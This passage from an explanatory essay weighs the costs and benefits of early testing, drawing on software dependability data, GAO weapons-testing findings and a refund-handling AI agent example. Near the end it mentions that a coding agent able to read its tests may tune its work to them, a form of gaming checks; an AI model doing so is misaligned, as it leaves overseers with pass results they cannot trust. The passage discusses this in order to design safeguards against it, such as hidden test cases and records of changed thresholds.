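If early evidence cut the share of teams with a serious late surprise from 60% to 30%, an experiment with about 42 teams per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% with the same probability would require nearly 400 teams per group. Hiring that many human teams would be very expensive, but AI coding agents could build hundreds of versions fairly cheaply. An experiment with agents would show whether the order of the work matters technically, but not whether managers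 facing a deadline act on bad news.

### The costs of starting early

Early evidence costs money even when it finds nothing. Boehm and Basili estimated from data on 161 projects that highly dependable software costs about 50% more to develop than software of low dependability. It is cheaper to maintain, so the two cost about the same over a lifetime in which maintenance takes 70% of the budget. The savings on maintenance may not make up for the extra development cost if the shop expects to replace an agent within a year.

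Delay can be more expensive than the tests. The shop needs roughly 300 undeserved requests to estimate the share the agent would pay, to within about five percentage points. At 100 requests a day, of which 8% are undeserved, shadow running would take more than five weeks. If staff spend $4 on each request in the meantime, the delay costs about $15,000. That is worth paying for a 10% chance of preventing the worst case of $150,000 in a month, but not for a 1% chance. The shop could also run the shadow stage for a week and collect the rest of the evidence during the limited release, when unapproved refunds can cost it at most $1,000 a day.

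The Pentagon made a similar objection in 2000. GAO had recommended holding major tests in a different budget year from major funding decisions, so that a bad result would be less of a threat to a programme. The Pentagon replied that this would delay weapons and raise their cost, and GAO dropped the idea. It asked instead that weapons demonstrate a set level of maturity before major approvals.

Running many early tests can also create false confidence. The SLAM-ER missile went through more than 6,000 tests, but the programme left out problems already known from an earlier missile, and the tests of the whole system were unrealistic. The missile failed when the Navy tried it in realistic conditions. The shop would repeat this mistake if it simulated a payment service that always replied within a second.

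When a project must pass tests to move forward, people have a reason to make the tests easier. GAO found that weapons managers postponed difficult tests because a failure could cost them their funding. Someone who wants to launch the refund agent might test it on simple fraud stories, or adjust the gate until it passes the known cases. Zabolotnii's repaired gates did much worse on new cases than on the ones used to repair them. A coding agent that can read the tests may tune its work to them even faster than a person would.

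The shop can limit this by hiding an outsider's test cases from the builders until the end of each stage. Once the builders have seen those cases, they become practice material, and the next stage needs new ones. The shop should also keep failed results and a record of any changes to the conditions, so that a reviewer can tell if, for example, the limit for undeserved refunds rose from 25% to 35% the day after the agent scored 33%.
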